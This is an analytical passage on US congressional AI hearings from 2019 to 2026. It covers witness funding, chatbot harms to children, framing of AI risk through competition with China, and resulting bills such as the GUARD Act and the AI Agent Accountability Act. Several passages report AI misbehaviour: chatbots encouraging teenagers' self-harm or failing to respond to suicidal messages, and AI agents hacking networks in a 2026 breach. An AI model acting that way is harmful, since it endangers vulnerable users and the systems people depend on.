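After Republicans returned to the White House, the charge of regulatory capture became a common argument against AI regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that the California safety law his company had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Like Levine, he answered the claim about small companies, but his reply doesn't show why Anthropic supported the law.

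In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revisited Horizon and its $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy. It noted that effective altruists and national security hawks both tended to favour limits on chip exports. That overlap makes the donors' influence harder to isolate, since a senator worried about China could support the limits without having heard of effective altruism.

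In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blogger's response, quotes the New York Post's coverage of the figures and calls that coverage deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals, so the total does not measure spending on AI alone. The Bull Moose Project counted about $611 million, or a tenth, as going to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

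The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI and said that advocates of "AI doomerism" didn't care about its consequences. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a network of political committees. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the network's backers. Anyone who distrusts safety researchers because of their donors' interests has the same reason to distrust Leamer. His backers' interest is more direct, because some of them own AI companies that regulation could make less profitable.

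### Disclosure, influence and the argument itself

A member of Congress who learns who pays a witness still has to find out whether the witness disclosed the money, whether it changed the testimony, and whether the argument is sound regardless.

Congress asked the witnesses to disclose little about their funding. The House could add questions about private grants and shareholdings above some amount to its disclosure form, and the Senate could adopt the same form. A professor with dozens of small gifts would find this tedious, and judging by POGO's figures, committees would have to enforce it. But the main grants in this dispute were already public, so collecting the information would take little work.

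Influence on their views is much harder to show. Russell was publicly warning about advanced AI in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy funded his centre. Bengio's institute received its grant in 2017, but he continued to think human-level AI was decades away until around 2023. Neither grant came shortly before the change of opinion that critics would expect it to cause.

Donors can still affect what Congress hears by choosing people who already agree with them. Suppose independent experts would recommend licensing 80 per cent of the time if it would work and 30 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. A senator who starts at 50 per cent and hears one such expert recommend licensing should become about 73 per cent confident that it would work (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3)). If a donor has hired only experts who favour licensing, they will recommend it whether or not it would work, so the senator should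 stay at 50 per cent however many of them testify, even if they are all sincere. The same would be true of a panel that a technology company or a civil rights foundation had assembled.

The senator can avoid this problem by examining witnesses' reasons. Who paid for Russell's laboratory doesn't affect whether his argument about switching off a machine is sound. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models, when he recommended open models to the Senate, but other engineers can check whether publishing models helps people find faults.

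Funding and employment matter more when members of Congress can rely only on the witness's judgment, as with Bengio's hundredfold estimate. A disclosure form would have added little to Amodei's warning about biological weapons, because everyone in the room knew where he worked. Anthropic's test results would have been more useful, since biosecurity experts could have checked his forecast against them.

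## Child safety and competition with China after 2024

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress from January 2025, so Republican chairs chose the subjects of hearings. Protecting children online and staying ahead of China already had support in both parties. Academics could still warn Congress about AI, but it helped if their warnings concerned teenagers or competition with China.

### Parents, a psychologist and a psychiatrist

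On 16 September 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on the harm that chatbots do to children. Three of the five witnesses were parents. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia each had a teenage son who died by suicide after long involvement with a chatbot. A third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, said that a chatbot had encouraged her son to harm himself and that he now lived in a treatment centre. All three had sued. The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. Hawley said he had also invited Meta and other companies, but none sent anyone.

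Prinstein is a borderline academic witness because he spoke for the APA and not for a university. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025) began by explaining that the brain regions that drive the craving for attention and approval mature quickly at puberty, while the region that restrains impulses keeps developing until the mid-20s. Prinstein called the result "all gas pedal and weak brakes". A chatbot that agrees with everything a teenager says gives constant approval, and the teenager misses the small quarrels with friends that teach compromise. A lonely teenager may then find people harder to deal with and go back to the chatbot.

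The House followed on 18 November with a hearing by the Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee. Two of its three witnesses worked at universities, John Torous as a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School and Jennifer King as a data privacy researcher at Stanford. The third, Marlynn Wei, was a psychiatrist and author.

*Written Statement of John Torous* (2025) reported that millions of Americans a week were using chatbots for mental health support, although nobody had designed them for it. Torous accepted that some people benefited, but his main complaint was that companies advertised benefits that researchers hadn't established.

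*Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025) dealt with what companies did with users' conversations. King had helped compare the privacy policies of six leading American developers. All six used customers' chats to train their models unless the customer opted out, and at least two seemed to offer no way to opt out. Half appeared to keep chats indefinitely. Only one said it tried to remove identifying details before training. The policies on children varied, and some didn't say whether the developer treated a 13-year-old's data differently from an adult's. King thought training on chats was dangerous because language models can memorise text and later repeat it word for word.

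### What the figures measured

Members heard many figures about young people and AI, and it was easy to confuse them.

| Figure | Who cited it, and from where | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Three in four teenagers | Torney, from his group's national poll | Had used an AI companion |
| Over half of young people | Prinstein, from the same group | Talked to a chatbot at least a few times a month |
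| Over half of those over 13; 10 to 20% of younger children | Prinstein, from an unpublished manuscript | Used generative AI |
| 26% of teenagers | House staff, from a 2024 Pew survey | Had used ChatGPT for schoolwork |
| About one in ten parents of a child aged 5 to 12 | House staff, from a 2025 Pew survey | Said the child used chatbots |
| Almost half of young children | Prinstein, from a Boston Children's Hospital report | Used voice assistants daily |

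Prinstein told senators that "almost half of young children are interacting with AI daily", in a passage about toys that talk back. In his written testimony, he explains that the figure was for voice assistants, which many families use to play music or set timers. The nearest figure for chatbots was Pew's one in ten, which relies on parents, who may not know. Torney said that only 37 per cent of parents were aware their children used AI. The share of young children using chatbots could therefore be higher than a tenth, but we can't work out how much higher from the voice assistant figure.

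The Republican staff wrote in their memo for the House hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025), that there was limited data on how many people, particularly those under 18, used chatbots and for how long.

The evidence that chatbots harmed teenagers was weaker than the evidence that teenagers used them. Prinstein said that teenagers who used AI for companionship were consistently lonelier and had worse mental health. But the studies were cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned people only once, so they can't show whether chatbots made teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers sought out chatbots. To support his claim, he cited an unpublished manuscript whose title refers to young adults. They fit his definition of adolescence, roughly ages 10 to 25, but most senators were probably thinking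 of younger people. He noted that some of his sources were preprints or preliminary data, and said Congress needn't wait for better evidence because decades of research had shown how much friendships matter.

One of his most striking claims had weaker support. He told senators that science had shown that many young people were more willing to trust AI than their parents or teachers, but his written testimony said only that emerging research suggested this. Judging by their titles, the two works he cited were about social media use and about advice for parents and teachers of young children.

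Torous quoted OpenAI's figure that over a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. According to the House memo, ChatGPT had nearly 800 million users a week, so this was roughly one user in 800. The figure covers all ages and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Even a small failure rate matters at this scale. If ChatGPT responded well to 95 per cent of these people, it would still respond badly to about 50,000 a week.

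He was equally careful about claims of benefit. His team reviewed the research on mental health chatbots in 2019 and 2025, and both times found little good clinical evidence. He described a randomised trial in which people with depression or anxiety felt better after using a chatbot, but the comparison group was on a waiting list and received nothing. "In clinical research, everything beats a waitlist control," he wrote, because people who get any attention tend to improve. The trial appears to be the Dartmouth one that the House staff memo cited when describing chatbots built with therapists' input.

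The strongest evidence came from Torney, who wasn't an academic. His group worked with Stanford Medicine to set up accounts posing as 14-year-olds and talk to Meta's chatbot. Even when the messages referred plainly to suicide, only about one conversation in five produced appropriate help. Torney said that Washington Post journalists had independently verified many of the findings. As with Buolamwini's work on face analysis, outsiders could test the product and others could repeat the test. The tests showed how the chatbot behaved, but they didn't measure how often real teenagers came to harm.

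### What remained of the accountability case

Witnesses at these hearings repeated much of the older argument for algorithmic accountability. Prinstein wanted independent experts to test any AI system before its release if children might use it, and developers to disclose their training data so that auditors could look for bias. King wanted companies to publish standard measures of harm and to give approved researchers access to training data. Whittaker had asked for much the same openness in 2019.

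Torous went beyond disclosure and wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself to regulate chatbots that make medical claims, whereas Marcus had proposed a safety review like the FDA's. Torous explained that companies avoided FDA regulation by offering to reduce "stress", which let them call their products wellness tools, while a product that treats "anxiety" may be a medical device. He asked for clear rules on which products need clearance before sale and how regulators should monitor them afterwards.

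Duty of care also remained under discussion, mainly through the senators. Blumenthal compared a chatbot to a car with faulty brakes and said that its maker should be accountable for the design, as his online safety bill would require. Two years earlier, Hartzog had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. He wanted them to protect everyone whose data companies used, whereas the 2025 discussion was almost entirely about minors.

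Witnesses no longer discussed race in their spoken testimony. The section on bias in Prinstein's written statement describes software that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The software treated past spending as a measure of illness, so it would rank a patient whose care had cost $8,000 as sicker than an equally ill patient whose care had cost $5,000. Because less money had historically gone to Black patients' care, the software scored them as healthier than they were. Prinstein also mentioned that face recognition made more errors on women and people of colour, the problem Buolamwini had testified about to Congress in 2019.

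Prinstein did not mention discrimination in the five points he summarised aloud, and no senator raised race. He returned to the subject after the hearing, in his answers to written questions from Democrats. When Chris Coons asked which studies were most needed, Prinstein (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, suggested giving chatbots descriptions of patients that differed only in race or gender and checking whether the advice changed. When Cory Booker asked why transparency mattered, Prinstein's first reason was that outsiders couldn't otherwise audit the systems for bias.

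King and Torous don't mention race in their written statements. In their memo, House staff listed biased training data among the risks Wei had identified, and cited an article co-written by Abeba Birhane, a scholar known for finding racist material in AI training data. The staff used the article mainly to argue that chatbots' fluent, confident answers can give users lasting false beliefs, and added that children were at greater risk.

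Witnesses' concern about surveillance shifted from the police to companies. In 2019 Garvie had warned about cities that could track everyone with cameras. Prinstein later warned about a teddy bear with cameras for eyes that collected data in a toddler's home, and King about companies that trained models on people's confessions. None of the three academics discussed what the police might do with the companies' records.

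Both parties could support this version of the case more easily. A chatbot can harm a child in any family, and Hawley drew attention to how one had turned Jane Doe's son against his parents' Christian beliefs. Prinstein offered another reason for agreement when he said the problem was how companies programmed chatbots to hold users' attention, "not the content". A rule about design is less likely than a rule about speech to violate the First Amendment. But the distinction is hard to draw for chatbots, because the most alarming behavior described at the hearing was what they had written. A rule requiring a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm would regulate both design and speech.

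The academics also declined to answer some questions. Jane Doe had said that Character.AI, the company she was suing, forced her into private arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100. When Booker asked whether Congress should ban this practice in cases involving minors, Prinstein replied that it was outside his expertise, and the panel included no law professor.

### Ding on using AI and inventing it

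Academics had made detailed arguments about China before Republicans took control. On 19 September 2023, at the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing where LeCun defended open models, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued that senators were measuring the wrong thing.

He distinguished *innovation capacity*, the ability to make breakthroughs first, from *diffusion capacity*, the ability to spread a technology through the whole economy. He thought diffusion capacity mattered more because AI, like electricity, is useful in almost every industry. He said the United States became the leading economic power in the late 19th century because it was better than its rivals at adopting technologies such as electricity on a large scale.

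Suppose one country's AI raises a firm's output by 20 per cent, but only a tenth of its firms use it. A rival country's AI raises output by only 12 per cent, but half of its firms use it. If all the firms are the same size, output rises by 2 per cent in the first country and 6 per cent in the second.

Ding thought China had a "diffusion deficit" because it lagged far behind the United States in adopting cloud computing and industrial software. By his count, 29 Chinese universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, against 159 American ones. His count is of universities, not graduates, so very large Chinese programmes could narrow the gap. It is also from 2023, and the deficit may have shrunk since.

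It therefore seems that a safety rule could strengthen the American position even if it delayed the next model. Hospitals and banks might adopt audited software sooner if they trusted it more. The argument is weaker for abilities that give an advantage to whoever gets them first, such as finding flaws in another country's computer networks or automating AI research.

### From loss of control to national security

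A witness can describe the same dangerous AI system as a threat its makers can't control or as a weapon that the wrong people could use, and the two descriptions lead to different laws.

| | Loss of control | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | The system itself, whoever built it | A rival state, spy or terrorist who uses it |
| Worry about published models | Nobody can withdraw them | Foreign governments can use them |
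| Usual remedy | Limits on the most capable systems | Better security, control of chip exports, a larger American lead |

In 2023 Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said that releasing capable models helped foreign governments as well as start-ups and universities. LeCun, by contrast, told senators that open sharing would let American researchers develop their work "faster than our adversary", according to Hendrix's transcript.

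The third witness, Benjamin Jensen of Marine Corps University, described how AI could contribute to a disaster while still under human control. He asked senators to imagine the Cuban missile crisis in 2030, with leaders on every side using software that sped up decisions until their agencies had no time to confer. An enemy could also feed the software false data so that it misidentified a school bus as a missile launcher. He recommended better training for analysts, better data and reformed bureaucracies, but didn't ask for AI development to slow down.

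By 2025 and 2026, members had come to treat human extinction and rivalry with China as related subjects. In June 2025, Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing of a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Hawley held his September 2026 hearing on rogue agents in a committee responsible for homeland security.

That month the House also held a session on AI governance, shortly before Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Revell (2026) reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, led it. Khanna was in the minority, so "led" may overstate his control. The expert was Miriam Vogel, chief executive of EqualAI, a non-profit founded out of concern about unconscious bias in AI. She wanted companies to govern AI at every stage, from design to use, and cited simulations in which ordinary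 uses of AI agents had escalated into crises. Simulations can show that a chain of failures is possible, but not how often it would happen.

Describing catastrophic risk as a national security problem gets it onto the agenda of committees that might otherwise ignore it, but leaves out part of Russell's argument. He said that a sufficiently capable system with a badly chosen objective would be dangerous whoever owned it, so an American victory in the race wouldn't remove the danger. A committee that asks only how to keep AI from China won't examine that claim.

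### The race as a reason not to slow down

Critics of regulation argued that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. According to Hendrix, Republicans at a House Energy and Commerce hearing on 21 May 2025 criticised the European Union's AI law and stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing with "American Dominance" in its title. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for the country's future than beating China in AI. He said the leading nation would "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military advantage. In *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, Quaggin (2026) reported support from both parties for keeping the lead.

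A small example can illustrate the logic of Banks's argument. Suppose the country in the lead gains 8 points and the other loses 8. Each country that races also adds a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 100 points, or 5 points on average. The table shows the average result for the United States.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0 | −13 |
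| United States races | +3 | −10 |

The United States is 3 points better off racing whatever China does. China can reason the same way, so both race and end up at −10, although both would have preferred a mutual pause. On these numbers, Banks is right that pausing alone is a mistake, but they also support an agreement that each side can check. Bengio wanted roughly that in 2023, when he named China as the first country to talk to.

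The answer also depends on the size of the loss and the value of the lead. If the disaster would mean a loss of 200 points, each racer adds 10 points of average loss to win a lead worth 8, and pausing is better even if China races. That is close to Russell's and Bengio's view. If the loss would be 100 points but the lead is worth only 4, pausing is again better, and Ding gave a reason to think that being first is worth less than senators assume. So a member who wants to use China as an argument against slowing down needs to defend estimates of both the value of the lead and the risk. The quoted remarks from the June hearing address only the value of the lead.

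Vogel questioned the premise that rules slow companies down. If good governance doesn't slow them down, Congress doesn't have to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. Her argument is plausible for testing and record-keeping, but much less so for a pause or for Kokotajlo's proposal to cut the computing power companies use for AI research.

Concerns about China could also be used to argue for regulation. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a security scandal that raised fears of advanced chips reaching China. AP reported that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said his conduct showed why Congress couldn't rely on companies to police themselves.

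### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House set out a framework for AI legislation in which, according to AP, it asked Congress to protect children, prevent a surge in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. AP's summary does not mention discrimination or loss of control. AP also reported that Trump regarded the industry as critical to global competition and resisted anything that might hinder it.

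Some of these aims matched what academics had asked for. Prinstein wanted Congress to protect children and fund school lessons about AI, Torous wanted more digital training for the public, and Marcus had argued for copyright owners' rights in 2023. The match was weakest on who should be responsible for protecting children. Lessons help children and parents cope with a risky product, while testing before release makes its developer responsible. Prinstein wanted both, and he told Booker that parental controls "do not go nearly far enough" because parents couldn't switch off a chatbot's tendency to agree with everything.

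The aim of preventing censorship could hinder some efforts to hold AI companies accountable. House Republicans had already accused universities that studied misinformation of building censorship tools, and a company might also call an order to correct a biased chatbot censorship.

Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that Democrats might do well to align their own proposals with the framework, but that it might be hard to do so and still convince their voters that the law addressed all their concerns.

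### Did the witnesses change, or the invitations?

Academics may have adapted their warnings to the subjects committees liked, or committees may have invited different academics. The five hearings below offer some evidence for the second explanation.

| Hearing | Subject | Witnesses with university posts |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence, September 2023 | AI and national security | 3 of 3 |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | Competition with China | None |
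| House Energy and Commerce, May 2025 | Regulation and American leadership | None listed, of 4 |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2025 | Chatbots and children | 1 of 5 (Prinstein, a borderline case) |
| House Energy and Commerce, November 2025 | Risks and benefits of chatbots | 2 of 3 |

At the two hearings of May 2025, executives, an investor, a business lobbyist and policy advocates testified in place of academics. One of the advocates was Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, which Whittaker had helped to found. Whittaker had testified for the institute in 2019 at a hearing about AI's effects on society. Kak testified at a hearing about American leadership, so Congress still heard from a critic of the industry, though the hearing's title favoured the industry's side.

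Committees did call academics on child safety, but from different fields than the best-known witnesses of 2019 and 2023, who were computer scientists and lawyers. Prinstein was a psychologist and Torous a psychiatrist. Neither had been known for arguments about policing or extinction, so their testimony wasn't a change of position. Prinstein had given the Judiciary Committee a similar warning about social media in February 2023.

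Russell also made much the same argument as he had to senators in 2023, telling AP in December 2026 that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". He didn't testify at any of these five hearings. The academics Sanders brought to the Capitol in April 2026 were also speaking outside the committee system when they warned of extinction.

Vogel is the best example of a witness whose subject seems to have moved, from biased software to AI agents that cause crises. Her organisation may have followed Congress's interests, or the technology, since companies weren't using AI agents widely when it started. Prinstein's treatment of bias is a smaller example. He wrote a section about it, left it out of his five-minute statement and came back to it when Democrats asked. He may have thought senators wouldn't be interested, or he may not have had time to cover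 it as well as the deaths of two boys.

Five hearings from five different panels can't settle the question. Comparing the same committee over time, as Ban and colleagues do, would be a better guide, and the table already includes one such pair. In May 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard no witnesses with listed university posts at its hearing on American leadership. Six months later, under the same party and full committee chairman, another of the committee's subcommittees heard two at its hearing on chatbots. The change of subject explains that difference better than party control does.

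## How Democrats and Republicans used each kind of testimony

The subject of a hearing largely determined which academics Congress heard, but party mattered more when members chose which of the academics' ideas to put into bills. Between 2019 and 2026, members of each party praised both witnesses on present harms and witnesses on catastrophic risk. They turned few of the witnesses' proposals into bills, and usually chose ones that fit goals they already had.

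### What Cummings and Jordan agreed about

Cummings opened the House Oversight Committee's May 2019 hearing by calling facial recognition a bipartisan issue and thanking Jordan's staff for their help. He said the software misidentified women and minorities much more often than white men, and that it had probably scanned him when he walked with protesters in Baltimore after Freddie Gray's death in 2015. He also addressed conservatives' concerns, saying that people under surveillance could be at a rally for gun rights or a march against abortion.

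In his opening statement, Jordan recalled an earlier hearing where the committee learned that the IRS used Stingrays, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate phones. He accused the IRS of having targeted people for their political beliefs, and said live facial recognition video reminded him of George Orwell's *1984*. He didn't mention race, sex or error rates.

Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, told the witnesses that they had hit "the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together", the news site Quartz reported. The two parties did agree, but only on part of the testimony. Jordan and Massie shared Garvie's fear of a government that can follow everybody, which is a reason to limit police and federal agencies. Buolamwini's audits also gave reason to impose duties on the companies that sold the software. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the ACLU's test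 had matched to a mug shot, said he had met with Amazon nine times about its product and was still getting more worried.

Cummings died that October, so nobody knows whether he and Jordan could have agreed on a bill. In June 2020 four Democrats proposed the moratorium Buolamwini had asked for. They were Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, who had attended the 2019 hearing. Their bill would have stopped federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it, and would have withheld some police grants from states and cities without similar bans. Versions introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023 stalled in committee.

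The testimony was probably one of several reasons for the bill. Americans were protesting against the murder of George Floyd, and in the week the bill was introduced, the New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false facial recognition match.

Republicans did support a narrower measure. In 2023 Merkley and John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, proposed restricting the Transportation Security Administration's use of face scans at airports. The bill addressed a concern like Jordan's, that the government would watch ordinary travellers, and members could support it without accepting that the software is racially biased.

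### How rules against bias became a party issue

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias and privacy risks. Whittaker asked the House for impact assessments of this kind that June, after the bill was introduced, so it can't have come from her testimony. The sponsors introduced it again in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

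Republicans at first supported some rules against algorithmic discrimination. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required the largest companies to assess their algorithms. Both members who voted against it were California Democrats. The bill never reached the House floor.

In April 2024, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the committee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, published a new draft privacy bill with similar protections. A revised version in June dropped those protections, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still disliked the bill, and the committee cancelled its vote.

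Jordan had meanwhile become chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. In February 2024, a subcommittee he led heard Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free speech group, warn that over-regulating AI would limit what people could learn from it. That same month, the committee's Republicans accused federally funded universities of building censorship tools. Jordan still feared government monitoring of people's politics, as he had in 2019, but he now believed some academic researchers were helping with it.

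President Trump turned this view into policy in 2025. In April he ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. Under that rule, which comes from *Griggs*, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. In July he signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", under which agencies may buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order describes the idea of unconscious bias as part of an ideology that distorts AI. It also uses language from the debate over catastrophic risk, calling diversity programmes "an existential threat to reliable AI". In a December order, Trump criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false answers.

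The July order responded to a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as America's founders, because its developer had overcorrected for bias. Buolamwini also wanted accurate products, so a rule on accuracy could in principle have covered both kinds of error. But the order applies to language models that the government buys, and does nothing for people misjudged by a lender's software or a police search.

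The parties also disagree about what accuracy requires. In the earlier lending example, the software approved 76 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of the other. A Democrat who supports the Algorithmic Accountability Act would want the lender to report and explain that gap. A Republican who agrees with Trump's order might see any attempt to close it as falsifying the prediction. Hartzog had warned senators that choosing a definition of fairness was a political decision, and by 2025 the choice followed party lines fairly closely.

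### Seven proposals and their sponsors

The table sets seven proposals beside the testimony they most resemble.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Closest testimony | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2019, most recently 2025) | Wyden, Booker, Clarke (all Democrats) | Whittaker on impact assessments | Never left committee |
| Facial recognition moratorium (2020, 2021, 2023) | Markey, Merkley, Jayapal, Pressley (all Democrats) | Buolamwini, Garvie and Guliani on police use | Never left committee |
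| Framework for an AI law (September 2023) | Blumenthal (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) | Altman, Marcus and Russell on licensing | An outline that never became a single bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Bengio and Saunders on outside testing | No floor vote |
| GUARD Act on chatbots and children (2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Parents' testimony of September 2025 | Passed committee 22 to 0; not yet law |
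| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Painter on the July breach, Ohm on liability | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Russell, Bengio and Hinton on loss of control | Introduced |

Hawley is the only Republican lead sponsor in the table, and every proposal there with a Republican sponsor includes him. A longer list would include other Republicans. Jay Obernolte of California is the Republican sponsor of the Frontier Act, which would license outside assessors of AI companies. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have a bill to give AI systems a "kill switch" that people can operate. Russell had asked senators in 2023 for a way to shut down a system and all its copies. Both bills deal mainly with severe risks.

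A bill can resemble testimony without having been caused by it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act came before the testimony it resembled, and OpenAI and several think tanks were promoting licensing at the same time as Marcus. It is more plausible that testimony influenced a bill when a sponsor attended the hearing, and Hawley and Blumenthal had attended more AI hearings together than almost anyone.

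### Hawley and Blumenthal from 2023 to 2026

The two senators' September 2023 framework addressed some concerns of both groups of witnesses. It would have required licences for powerful general models such as GPT-4 and for AI in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Its provision for lawsuits over privacy and civil rights was probably Hawley's main contribution, since he had preferred lawsuits to an agency when he questioned Marcus.

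They had already introduced part of it as a bill in June 2023, to make clear that AI companies couldn't use the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. Hawley tried to pass the bill that December by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it.

Their 2025 bill was narrower than the framework and did not include its licences for facial recognition. The Department of Energy would test AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a developer who released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Roll Call, the department would look for loss of control, use of a system as a weapon by a foreign adversary, erosion of civil liberties, and damage to competition and the job market.

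In September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents and the warnings from Anthropic's staff, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. In the letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to the country's computer networks. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson had said two days earlier that Congress shouldn't "smother American innovation", and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

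By then, members disagreed about extinction as much within each party as between the parties. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, while her party's leaders planned to take up only a bill on data centres, as Solender reported. Among Democrats, Greg Landsman of Ohio called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt, because even the industry wanted it. But the senior House Democrat who had questioned Coxon's credibility also said of him, "I think he's wrong."

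### The bill on chatbots and children

The GUARD Act, which has gone further than any other bill in the table, came out of the parents' hearing. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, about six weeks after Raine, Garcia and Jane Doe testified. It would ban people under 18 from using companion chatbots and require companies to check users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, as Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported. Its co-sponsors included Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and the Democrats Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly.

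Senators narrowed the bill before the vote. The age check now applies only to companion chatbots, those that simulate friendship, emotional closeness or therapy, rather than to every AI product. The committee also softened a provision in an earlier draft that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. It raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence.

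The bill follows the parents' testimony more closely than the academics'. Its ban by age responds directly to the death of a child whose chatbot acted as a companion. The bill would also stop chatbots from posing as licensed therapists, as the American Psychological Association, Prinstein's organisation, had been asking regulators to do. But its main provisions don't include the independent tests and disclosure of training data that Prinstein also wanted. Those measures would have helped children who use homework chatbots, as well as adults.

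Cruz voted for the GUARD Act but had introduced a rival bill the same week with one other Republican and two Democrats. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes the rival bill as a system of parental controls and consent that varies with a child's age. Garcia's case shows the weakness of that approach, since she had no idea what her son was doing. It also shows a weakness in the GUARD Act, because a teenager who got past the age check would be using a product that nobody had to make safer for teenagers. Alex Padilla, the California Democrat, supported the GUARD Act but worried about companies collecting everybody's identity documents.

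Both parties agree on the problem, but Congress hasn't enacted a law. In August a Senate committee approved four proposals on children's online safety, including some on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in mid-November that senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

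### Hawley treats AI as a product

At the September 2026 hearing on attacks by agents, Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he thought the question let companies off too lightly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he objected to "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". Although they rarely agree with conservative Republicans, DAIR researchers who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" had also objected in 2023 to shifting blame from companies to machines.

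Hawley called an AI agent a product and said a reckless maker should pay if its product crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. This approach would work for both groups of witnesses because the person suing wouldn't need a theory about superintelligence. A court would ask what the product did, whom it hurt and whether the company should have prevented the harm, and it could ask the same about a hiring tool or a face-matching program.

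Hawley's bill covers much less than that. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Murphy had introduced by 1 October (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), applies only to harm from hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable, under both civil and criminal law, if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such conduct.

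This partly solves the intent problem Ohm described, because prosecutors would have to prove what the company knew. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the agents in the July breach could hack, since it was testing that ability. The argument in court would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

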